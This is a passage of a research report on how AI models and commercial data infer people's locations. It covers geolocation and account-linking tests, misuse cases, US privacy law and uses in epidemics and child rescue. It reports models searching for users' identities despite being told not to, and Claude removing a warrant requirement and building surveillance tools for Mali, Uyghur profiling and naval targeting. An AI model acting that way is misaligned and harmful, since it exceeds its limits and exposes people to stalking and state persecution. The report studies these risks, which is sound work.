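An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area, but for half of the users the guess was further off. Very close guesses were rarer than with photographs. Only 135 users (8%) could be reliably placed within 1 km by any of the six models. The two tests used different people and different measures of location, but they suggest that text is better for finding someone's city and photographs are better for finding the street. An observer who has both can use the posts to narrow down where the pictures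 were taken.

Of those 135 users, 95 had given an explicit location detail, such as a university hall, a named venue, a street or a postcode. Another 17 had given no such detail, and the models located them from slang, local radio and television, transit lines, events and sports teams. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, because the model had worked out the metropolitan area and guessed its centre, and the user happened to live nearby. Deleting explicit details would have helped the 95 users who gave them, but the 17 located from indirect clues could hardly have known what to remove.

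The test may understate what a determined observer could do. It used only a week of posts, and Anthropic's chart of the results, *GeoText User Geolocation*, counts it as a miss when a model declined to place a user. Anthropic also restricted the models from identifying users and expects that they would do better without that limit. Some models tried to identify users anyway. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname, and two models searched for it or for family records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

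### Linking accounts

The nurse might also complain about her shifts on a forum under a pseudonym. Those posts would supply the times that her photographs lack, if an observer could tell that both accounts were hers. Identifying accounts that belong to the same person is called account linking.

Anthropic tested models on 200 sets of invented posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook, set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to group the accounts by owner and decide which owners were targets, associates or bystanders. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium sets, but fell behind when the invented people took more care to hide.

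A typical set of invented posts contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic says an analyst would take about 2.5 hours to read that much, at about 250 words a minute, while Mythos Preview produced its complete assessment in about 11 minutes. The analyst's time covers only reading, so the comparison understates the difference in speed. It does not show that the model's assessments were as good as an analyst's. Because the posts were repetitive and artificial, Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models and not as a forecast for real accounts.

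Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on real accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed the names, handles and links, and an agent with web search then tried to name each person from what remained. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

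Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise who they are probably reveal more in their posts than people who are hiding. Their attack did much worse at matching Reddit users across different film communities. When it was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found only 2.8% of the users, while an older statistical method found none.

### The argument that cost was the protection

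Anthropic argues that much of what protects people from intelligence targeting "is not secrecy so much as cost". The clues are already public, for sale or in some agency's files, and most people were safe because the skilled labour needed to search and combine them was expensive. Models now do much of that labour cheaply, so people protected only by the expense have lost that protection. Lermen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pseudonymous accounts, stressing that models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, at a much lower price.

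The clues are plentiful. US federal agencies buy location data from the advertising trade without a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. But many clues are poor, as the mismatched records in the Shanghai study showed. The supply can also shrink. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), more than 500 million people had switched on Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. In July 2025 Google moved those records from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer search them for the police.

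The work needed to trace someone's movements never protected everyone. Investigators have always been willing to spend weeks on a fugitive or a prominent dissident, and a jealous former partner may do the work unpaid. Models make these searches faster, which increases the danger to people who were already most at risk. The larger change is that many more people become exposed, including people like the nurse, whom a stranger would not have thought important enough for a week of an analyst's time.

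How much labour models save depends on how sure the observer needs to be. Models can now do the reading and sorting cheaply, and this doesn't require the best models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the surveillance operations Anthropic found on its platform used less powerful versions of Claude, and that Mali's government ended up running its system on other models. Confirming the answers still takes a lot of work. If a company ran the Hacker News search on 10,000 people with the same results, it would pay $10,000 to $40,000 and get about 6,700 right names and 740 wrong ones. Spending an hour to check each name would take one person about four years.

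As with the agents in the Swiss experiment, false matches become a bigger problem when few of the people searched for can be found. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find 9% of the matches while 90% of its answers were right. By their formula, that would require wrong answers for at most about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to establish an error rate that low. If the attack gave wrong answers for one in 10,000 such accounts, only about 8% of its answers would be right.

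The police investigation behind *Chatrie* shows why location matches need confirmation. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, officers obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones nearby. They narrowed 19 users to nine and then to three by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew of the robber's, and Google supplied the three names. According to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026), two of the three apparently had nothing to do with the robbery. Detectives had to do further work before anyone was charged.

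An observer who has to be right must still check a model's answers. A scammer or harasser may not care about accuracy and can act on every answer, harming strangers when the model is wrong. The argument that models reduce the work of surveillance is therefore strongest for people who can tolerate errors, and weaker for those who need to find one particular person with confidence.

### When the whole is more private than its parts

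American law has also treated the difficulty and expense of surveillance as a protection for privacy. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier observation that, before the digital age, following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every movement, even though anyone on the street could see each trip.

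The idea that a long record can be more private than any of its parts is called the mosaic theory, because no single tile of a mosaic shows the picture. In the 1970s, the US government used a version of it to refuse requests for documents, arguing that harmless-looking fragments could reveal secrets in combination. It later became an argument against the government under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), FBI agents had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against the government because attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices, in separate opinions, treated the long tracking as an invasion of privacy in itself.

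According to an appeals court quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a long record of someone's movements supports deductions about what a person "does repeatedly, what he does not do, and what he does ensemble", meaning in combination. One visit to a clinic might be a check-up or a lift for a friend. Weekly visits suggest treatment, and it would also be informative if they stopped.

Courts used to judge each step of an investigation separately, according to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court judged the record as a whole. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, covering 127 days, without a warrant based on probable cause. Each point placed the phone only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, which the government argued was too vague to matter.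 The Court disagreed, because police could combine the points with other information to deduce where Carpenter had been. By five votes to four, it held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026. The government argued that two hours of location records were too few to reveal much, and the Court replied that constitutional protection does not begin only when an intrusion "goes too far". It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems plausible for phone records, since courts no longer have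 to decide how many location points amount to a search.

The mosaic theory may be the only argument against assembling a record of someone's movements from public material. A police officer who looks at one of the nurse's public photographs does not invade her privacy, so a court could object to a model combining ten years of them only if the combining were itself the intrusion. *Carpenter* does not settle whether it is, because the Court called its decision narrow and did not question conventional tools such as security cameras. *Chatrie* does not settle it either, because it relied on treating Location History as a private journal that users had not really chosen to share. Neither ruling would help the nurse against her former partner, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government.

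## Stalking, targeting and state surveillance

In most documented cases, whoever tracked someone had bought the location data, intercepted it or collected it with a hidden device. AI models mostly helped to write the software or sort the results. When models have inferred locations themselves, they have mainly used photographs and social media posts, and the evidence on this use is more about what models can do than about harm people have suffered.

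### Partners, stalkers and harassers

A current partner rarely needs a model to track a victim, because he may know her passwords, share her phone plan or be able to hide a tracker in her bag. Unlike a photograph, a hidden tracker keeps reporting where she is. In 2022 the news site Motherboard obtained 150 police reports that mentioned Apple's AirTag, a coin-sized tracker meant for finding lost keys. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police after her phone warned her that somebody else's tag was moving with her. Half of those women suspected a man they knew, such as a former partner.

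Inference becomes useful to a stalker once that access ends. If the nurse moved house to escape her former partner and replaced her phone, his tracker and her old address would be useless. But he would still know which hospital she travels to, and a model could combine that with the skyline in a picture from her new balcony to help him work out where she lives.

In 2019, a stalker in Tokyo located a pop singer from her selfies without using AI. According to the BBC, he enlarged the photos until he could see a railway station reflected in her pupils, then matched it to Google Street View. He waited at the station, followed her home and attacked her. He had also studied the position of the curtains and the direction of the light in her videos to work out which flat was hers.

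GeoSpy is a commercial photo geolocation tool made by Graylark Technologies, a Boston company. In January 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could use it, and that people in GeoSpy's online community had asked for help finding particular women. The founder had pushed back against those requests, and the company closed the tool to the public after 404 Media asked about it. Later, 404 Media reported that the Miami-Dade sheriff's office and the Los Angeles police had bought access. The requests are good evidence that some people want to use such a tool for stalking, but it is not known whether anyone found a woman that way. Closing GeoSpy to the public also did little to prevent such use, since general chatbots and open-weight models now do the same job.

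The tests by Privacy International and Lu likewise measured what models can do with ordinary people's pictures, not how often stalkers use the models. A shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that such use is rare, because a victim has no way to notice that a model has analysed her public photographs, whereas an AirTag eventually triggers a warning on her phone.

Harassers have used bought data to expose people rather than find them. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercial app data and looked for a phone that was regularly at a senior American priest's residence and office. It then used that phone's movements to report that he had visited gay bars and used a gay dating app, and he resigned. The Pillar already knew whom it was looking for and re-identified his phone from his home and workplace, so a model would have saved it a few hours at most.

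Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how Nicolas Baudoux, a reporter at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, used a free sample from a US data broker, covering only two weeks, to find out where a colleague had been.

A harasser could start with every phone seen at a clinic or a protest and use AI agents that can look people up to find the owners' names. The Swiss experiment cost $2.24 per attempt, so searching for the owners of 200 phones at that rate would cost about $450. Nobody is known to have done this, and the success rate on real broker data would probably be lower than in the experiment.

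Today's models are better suited to scams than to stalking. A fraudster who knows that a young woman is in Lisbon can ring her parents, claim that she has been arrested there and ask for money. The fraudster needs to know only the city, the level at which models are most reliable, and a wrong guess wastes one phone call. But the evidence shows only that models can infer the city, not that scammers use them to do so, and travellers often name the city in their captions anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company shut down on its own platform, describes criminals who had less need to guess locations. One suspected affiliate of the hacking group ShinyHunters ran a shop for stolen payment cards that included an interactive map of the victims' addresses.

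### Phones tracked through advertising

The best-documented commercial system for tracking people is Webloc, which uses location data from phone apps and digital advertising. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the US surveillance vendor Penlink has sold it since the two companies merged in 2023. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reconstructs how the system works from contracts, specifications and a leaked sales proposal to the police in El Salvador. According to the proposal, Webloc would provide records from 500 million devices, updated every four to 24 hours. A later US contract document specifies three years of historical data.

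An analyst can draw a boundary on a map and get a list of the phones that were inside it at a given time. A second boundary narrows the list to phones that were in both places. The analyst can then pick one phone and see where it spends its nights and days, which usually reveals the owner's home and workplace. The system can send an alert when that phone turns up somewhere new, or when an unfamiliar phone enters a chosen area. It can also compare the places phones have visited to suggest which owners know each other. The names of nearby Wi-Fi networks can also help identify people, since many contain a surname or an employer's name.

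The Los Angeles police described their purchase as "commercially available anonymized data". According to the El Salvador proposal, however, the system's purpose is to identify the person behind the device.

None of those steps needs a modern AI model. In 2007, Krumm was already inferring homes from where cars stopped at night. Webloc is powerful because its dataset is large and officers can search it on a map without any training in statistics. Webloc is an add-on to Tangles, a social media product that does use AI. In March 2026 a Hungarian security service bought licences for both, along with a package listed as "Full AI", which is understood to cover facial recognition, language processing and automated analysis. A customer with all of these could match an online account to a location trace. Citizen Lab documents the purchase but does not describe a case of Hungary doing this.

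Police in Tucson, Arizona, used location data to search for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, including one of "thousands of dollars of cigarettes". They found an apartment to which the phones returned after each crime, a bar where the suspect worked and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend. This use of location data is more convincing than most, because coincidence becomes less likely with each additional crime. The department had bought the location-data system for sex-trafficking cases, with money from a border security fund, but also used it to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

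The Texas case rested on much less evidence. Officers had found a shop receipt and were looking for a driver they suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. According to the Texas Observer's reporting, which Citizen Lab summarises, an analyst found six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. Unless the driver had passengers with phones, at least five of the six belonged to people with no connection to the case, and all six did if the driver's phone was missing from the data. The sheriff would not tell the Observer whether the leads had produced an arrest.

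Citizen Lab notes that much advertising location data is inaccurate, but argues that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance as long as the dataset includes the target's identifier. That seems right when an agency already knows which phone it wants to track. It is less true when the agency starts from a place and looks for phones that were there, because an inaccurate location can wrongly implicate someone who was elsewhere.

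It is hard to tell how well these tools work. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that either the technology was a waste of money or the police were hiding it from the courts. Both explanations have some support. Pinal County, Arizona, paid around $90,000, but a spokesman for its sheriff said that one analyst had used the tool only a few times. In Los Angeles, queries to the Cobwebs system rose from 136 in 2022 to 1,319 in 2023, which suggests that officers there found it useful.

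Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers, and that its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive places. That consent is presumably the kind people give when they let a weather app use their location. Penlink also said its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Citizen Lab could not verify what the data now contain.

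Webloc's customers are more widespread than governments would admit. Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom of information requests to European and British bodies, and 39 UK police departments would neither confirm nor deny holding information about Webloc. Hungary was the first confirmed European customer. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) also identifies Austria's interior ministry as a customer, and reports that a Bloomberg investigation found customers in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel.

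Philippin and Rouget (2026) report in *Un programa espía israelí reservado a la policía se vende ya* that a vendor has confidentially sold large French companies an Israeli program that can locate millions of phones over several years and was supposed to be reserved for the police. An employer could use it to track its staff, or a journalist investigating the company, without the oversight that at least nominally applies to police.

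### Soldiers as targets

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data in attempts "to target or surveil" its personnel. The reports concerned Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress published the command's written answers in a letter to the Pentagon.

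The members of Congress describe this as the first official confirmation that adversaries use such data to target US troops in an active war zone. The command's wording is a little weaker, since it covers surveillance as well as targeting and doesn't link any attack to the data. Congress had asked the Pentagon for more details but had not received them. Still, the command took the threat seriously enough to circulate assessments of it to the people responsible for protecting its troops.

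Finding soldiers in broker data takes no sophisticated inference, because bases are in known places. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that appeared to spend time at or near 11 military sites in Germany, and could follow some of them off base. In 2016 a government contractor had already shown US special operations commanders the danger by tracking phones from their bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area.

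The services have since tried switching off the advertising ID on official phones. Wyden and Harrigan (2026) published confirmations of this from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, but noted that location data from military sites was still on sale. They suggest that the services may have acted too recently or incompletely (the Air Force finished only in late July 2026), that brokers may be able to recognise a phone without the ID, or that the data may come from personal phones. Personal phones seem likely to account for much of it, since Central Command does not ban them in its region and relies on policies about how people set them up.

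A model did contribute to another operation against US forces. Anthropic found that a user linked to Iran had used Claude to help build a program that compiled "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces in the region. The program brought together material that was all public or for sale, including names of personnel from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

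### Governments that build their own systems

Anthropic's other surveillance cases differ in where the location information came from, which largely determines how much a model could add.

| Who was behind it | Source of location information | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Call records, texts and calls on all three mobile networks | Engineered the software |
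| S2T, a commercial vendor | Social media posts from Iran and the Gulf | Estimated where users were and sorted them by group and politics |
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Chat groups followed by Uyghurs in Syria | Matched accounts, located people and businesses, drafted approaches |
| A local Chinese state security bureau | Information about public events abroad | Compiled venues and routes |
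| Iran-linked developer | Number-plate cameras and intercepted phone identifiers | Designed parts of the software |

The Mali system, called Lakana 360, is the largest. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, match individuals to the national biometric register and infer secret meetings. It can also send an alert when someone on a watch list enters a chosen area. A language model running on the agency's own machines writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Claude removed the warrant requirement for these dossiers at the operator's request.

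Anthropic does not explain how the platform infers secret meetings. The usual method is to look for phones that were at the same mast at the same time, or that went silent together. This produces many false alarms. Suppose a watch list has 1,000 people in a city with 500 masts, and each person is equally likely to be near any mast. In any given hour, about 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs would share a mast by chance. Requiring the same pair to share a mast on two separate evenings would cut that to about two. But real people are not spread at random, so many of the repeated matches would be neighbours, colleagues or people who use the same bus station, and an agency that arrests people on this basis will arrest some who have never met.

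Phone companies already had the records, so the state did not need a model to obtain them. Claude did the work of a software team, which would otherwise have cost much more or required a foreign vendor. Banning the account stopped that help but left the finished platform running. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures, journalists and activists by Mali's security services, though Anthropic does not tie any particular detention to Lakana 360.

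In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, a vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean and whose product was the inference itself. The account's user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. The six demographic groups included clerics, soldiers and the diaspora, and the platform labelled users abroad as supporters or opponents of the government. The results went into Arabic briefings that looked like government reports.

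Judging by Anthropic's test on a week of tweets, a model can often place such users in the right city but seldom on the right street. City-level accuracy is enough for a government that wants to know which cities its critics live in or which exiles to watch. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its later stages had reached real targets. The confidence ratings may have made guesses about people's politics look more reliable than they were.

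In the Syrian case, the user, whom Anthropic assesses with low confidence to be a contractor for Chinese state security, had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels by other means. Claude turned these into structured profiles, matched identities across platforms and helped locate particular people and Uyghur businesses. The profiles noted who was short of money, who had lost faith in the cause and who still had family in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could put pressure on relatives. The user then tried to recruit paid informants with access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in.

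The locations mattered less here than their combination with the chats and conversations. A visitor could compile a list of Uyghur shops, but an operator who spoke no Arabic could not have read the chats, chosen the vulnerable people and held a conversation with them on their own. Anthropic gives no figures for how precisely Claude located individuals or how often it was correct.

The Chinese bureau's requests were simpler and concerned people's future locations rather than their past ones. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. March organisers have to publish most of these details, but a model makes it practical to collect them daily for every event on a list.

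States also steal location data outright. Hackers whom Anthropic connects to Russian espionage broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They combined device identifiers with stolen guest records to pick out people linked to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. They used AI throughout the operation, but a hotel's guest records show who is staying there without any inference.

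Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and only from activity it had noticed on its own platform. They cannot show how common such work is, or what governments do with models that nobody supervises. Claude refused some of the requests and complied with others.

### What US agencies can buy without a warrant

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought licences for Tangles and Webloc worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. It had bought phone location data before. In 2023 an internal watchdog found that ICE and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security, including the border agency, had broken federal law in buying such data, mainly because they had not completed the required privacy assessments. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress asked for an investigation into the new purchases. The Defense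 Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2022 that it also buys and searches Americans' location data without a warrant.

No US federal statute clearly forbids government agencies from buying location data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act limits what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but it does not cover brokers with no direct relationship to the user. Agencies also argue that buying the data is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, because any company could buy it, the user agreed to share it, and nobody was forced to hand it over.

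*Chatrie* weakens that argument but does not settle the question. The Court held that police conduct a search when they access a person's location history held by a third party, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). A broker is a third party, and three years of Webloc data can reveal far more than the two hours at issue in *Chatrie*. If tapping "allow" for Google did not give up a user's privacy, it is hard to see why tapping "allow" for a weather app should. But Google was responding to a warrant, while brokers sell willingly, and a court might decide that a willing sale changes the outcome. Don Bell, a lawyer at the Constitution Project quoted by CyberScoop, thinks Congress still needs to outlaw warrantless purchases.

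The question may take years to reach the Supreme Court, because a defendant can challenge a purchase only after learning of it. Police often use location data to find a lead and then build the case from other evidence, which may be why the Texas lawyers found no trace of Tangles in court. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025, Montana banned most such purchases by its own agencies.

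### Limits on the sellers

Phone companies face stricter rules than brokers because communications law requires them to protect customers' data. In 2018 journalists revealed that a Missouri sheriff had used a prison-phone company's service to track people's phones, including those of other officers, without court orders. The service got this data from the carriers through middlemen. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for mishandling such data.

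The companies argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, but its reasoning weakened the fines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court held that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. A carrier can therefore ignore a fine, with no interest or penalty, and wait to see whether the department sues within five years. The carriers in this case had already paid and got no refund, but the ruling gives carriers less reason to pay future fines.

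The US regulates location data brokers mainly through individual Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel restricts the sale of data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Removing a person's clinic visits from the data would hide those visits from most buyers, but the data would still show the person's home, workplace and daily route.

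Two federal measures restrict sales to foreign buyers. A 2024 law bans brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including precise locations, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 restricts bulk sales more broadly and requires other foreign buyers to promise not to resell to hostile countries. That promise is difficult to check once a dataset has left the country. Central Command's threat reports came after both measures, but adversaries may have used older data or brokers outside the US, so the reports don't prove that the measures failed.

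Maryland and Oregon now ban the sale of precise location data outright. Since August 2026, brokers in California have had to process deletion requests that residents submit once through a state website. Wyden and his colleagues urged the Pentagon to enrol all its Californian personnel in this system.

European law looks much stricter on paper. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose generally cannot pass it on for an unrelated one, and Citizen Lab thinks apps probably cannot lawfully supply data for government surveillance. Yet Webloc has customers in Hungary, Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. Police forces work under separate rules, and national security is largely a matter for each member state. The apps and brokers that supply the data are therefore more promising targets for privacy regulators, because the GDPR plainly applies to them. Citizen Lab has urged the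 Hungarian regulator to investigate them.

Uren (2026), in *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation*, argues that the US should restrict the sale of precise location data. A warrant requirement would bind American agencies, but it would not stop French companies, foreign armies and harassers from buying the same records. But a ban would also cut off researchers and planners who depend on the data. It would have made no difference in Mali, where the records came from the phone networks, or in Syria, where people had typed the information into a chat.

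## Benefits of the same abilities

The abilities that could expose the nurse also help health workers follow an epidemic and help police find abused children. But a stalker has to know where one particular person is, while an epidemiologist may only need to know how many people travelled from one district to another. It therefore matters whether each benefit requires an individual's exact position or only totals over many people.

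### Following an epidemic

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit, used records from Vodacom Congo, the country's largest phone company, to estimate where the virus might spread next (*Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara*, 2026). For the three weeks before the first known death, its analysts identified every phone active in the three health zones where the outbreak probably began. They then counted how many of those phones appeared in each other zone over the following month.

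Lita, in the same province, had received 22% of the phones but reported no cases, so Flowminder advised officials to check how well they were looking for cases there. Lita confirmed cases within days. Eight of the ten zones at the top of the list had confirmed cases by 1 June, and all ten had by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026). Even in November, the virus was affecting only 67 of the country's 519 zones, so ten out of ten is far more than chance would predict.

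The result is less impressive when compared with a map, since all ten zones are in the province where the outbreak began. Phone data add more for distant places. The World Health Organization strengthened its operations in Kisangani, a river port that does not border the affected areas, before the first cases appeared there. The method also missed some places, including Goma, which had cases but ranked 45th, and another zone with cases that ranked 127th.

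A later study in *Science* found that phone data from March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which zones would report infections. Public data on travel times also worked well, according to Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?*, so responders may sometimes manage without phone records. Good forecasts did not contain the outbreak. CIDRAP's *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests* reports 11,463 cases and 5,597 deaths by November. The evidence shows that officials could use the data to decide where to look, but not how many lives that saved.

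Flowminder published only percentages for whole zones, and no individual's records left Vodacom. Calculating those percentages required individual traces, because the analysis had to match a phone seen in Bunia in April to the same phone in Beni in May. Vodacom already holds these records for billing, so the analysis does not require another copy. The published percentages can still pose a risk, because the smallest are 0.01% of a group of hundreds of thousands, or a few dozen phones, and the attacks on London's transport counts worked best on small groups. A health zone is large enough that such a figure reveals little about anyone, and a publisher can add noise for further protection.

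More detailed movement data do not necessarily produce better forecasts. In *Mobility data resolution needed to inform predictive models of spatial epidemic spread*, Pullano, Bansal and colleagues (2026) summarised the records of 9.5 million phones in Senegal at three levels of detail. The most detailed summary linked each place where a phone was active to the next, the second linked people's homes to everywhere they spent time, and the coarsest linked each home only to the person's most-visited other place. The researchers simulated epidemics with each summary and compared the results with the order in which COVID-19 reached different parts of the country in 2020.

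On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the coarsest summary scored 0.77, the middle one 0.65 and the most detailed one 0.24, assuming that each infected person infected 1.5 others. The most detailed summary did badly because it broke up long journeys. If a trader makes calls while travelling from Dakar to Touba, that summary records several short trips, so the direct link between the two cities looks weak, even though the virus had spread between them early on.

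A better method might still make use of the extra detail in the full records, which contain everything in the coarse summaries. But the result suggests that a phone company could calculate the summary itself and give epidemiologists what they need. The comparison covers one country, with movement data from 2013. Movement also becomes less informative as an epidemic goes on. For COVID-19, the link between movement and case growth weakened after the first stay-at-home orders ended, according to *Mobile phone data analyses for public health research*.

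Contact tracing is an exception because health workers have to find each person a patient may have infected. Nigeria monitored 62 people after its only Ebola case in this outbreak. But phone-mast records are too coarse to show who shared a room with a patient, so tracers mostly rely on asking people.

### Counting the displaced and planning transport

After a disaster, aid agencies need to know how many people have left and where they have gone. *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues, 2011) used data from 1.9 million SIM cards that had made calls both before the 2010 Haiti earthquake and months after it to estimate that Port-au-Prince had lost a net 20% of its population. The destinations in the phone data were similar to those in a later survey of 2,500 households. *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to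 Natural Disasters?* reports that the phone estimates were much closer to the survey results than the estimates agencies had used during the crisis.

Most of that work was retrospective, but when cholera broke out in Haiti later in 2010, the team delivered estimates within 12 hours of receiving the data. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, analysts took nine days to set up a system covering 12 million phones, and estimated that 390,000 more people than normal had left the Kathmandu valley (*Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data*). A systematic review, *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, rated the certainty of the Haiti evidence as very low. That seems fair for a single observational study, especially as it could not include people who lost their phones in the 2010 earthquake. An agency can decide where to send tents without knowing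 where each family went.

Transport planners also need totals, and many of their models start from a table of the number of trips between each pair of zones. In Yin and colleagues' study of Shenzhen, the zones were on average about 1.3 km or 2 km across. Fewer than 2% of the pairs carried 80% of the traffic, so the figures that matter most for a new bus route are large ones. The researchers built the table by following each phone from one call to the next. They also made a version that left out movements taking less than 5 minutes, since a phone can switch masts without moving, and those taking more than 100 minutes, since someone who makes no calls for hours may have taken several trips.

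The distortion that Yin and colleagues measured came from blurring the traces before counting trips. A phone company could avoid it by counting trips in its exact records and releasing only the totals. The study tested the accuracy of the table but not whether anyone's journey improved, so the evidence of benefit is weaker here than for epidemics.

### Finding where a picture was taken

Photo geolocation is different because its main beneficial uses require identifying the exact place in a particular picture. When someone posts a video and says it shows a missile strike on a hospital, a journalist has to establish which building it shows, not just which city.

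Postma and Ramalho found that the best models could narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions. Bellingcat is developing tools to help AI agents geolocate better, but its investigators still confirm the exact spot themselves. A journalist can use a model's guess as a starting point and discard it if the walls and trees at that location do not match.

Sometimes the investigators are looking for a hidden person. In April 2026, investigators at an event at Europol, the EU's police agency, searched for Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken. They passed information about 45 of them to the Ukrainian authorities, according to Euronews (2026). Russian nationals had adopted some of the children, while others were in re-education camps or psychiatric hospitals. The investigators used various digital tools, so photographs were probably only part of the search. Although the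 purpose is different, finding a child in a private household is much the same task as finding the nurse in her new flat.

Europol also asks the public for help through its Trace an Object page, which shows details cropped from images of child abuse, such as a bag or a piece of clothing, in the hope that somebody recognises where they came from. CyberAlert's *Global Europol taskforce identifies 18 child victims of sexual abuse* gives an older count of 27,000 tips, which led to the identification of 23 children and five prosecutions. Bellingcat reported that a landscape in one image was in Ukraine.

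TraffickCam identifies hotel rooms in photographs of trafficking victims. *TraffickCam* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) explains that such photographs can help verify where a victim has been and suggest where traffickers may operate next. Travellers upload pictures of their rooms through an app, and the system turns each picture into a list of numbers. Investigators black out the victim in a photograph, and the system returns the rooms whose lists are most similar to that photograph's.

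By early 2023, the database held 12 million images of about 500,000 hotels, according to Global Sisters Report's *Sisters inspire help fund app used anti trafficking work*. Travellers' snapshots produced the most correct matches because, like the victims' pictures, they lack professional lighting. In chains that furnish every room identically, a scratch on a lamp can be the only clue. The traffickers have usually left before the police arrive, so most matches serve as evidence in court. Hoodline's *St Louis Travel App Turns Hotel Snapshots Into Predator Hunting Ammo* (2026) describes an exception, in which a match to a screenshot from a live stream led to a rescue. The developers do not know the total number of rescues, but the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told them it used the database daily and successfully.

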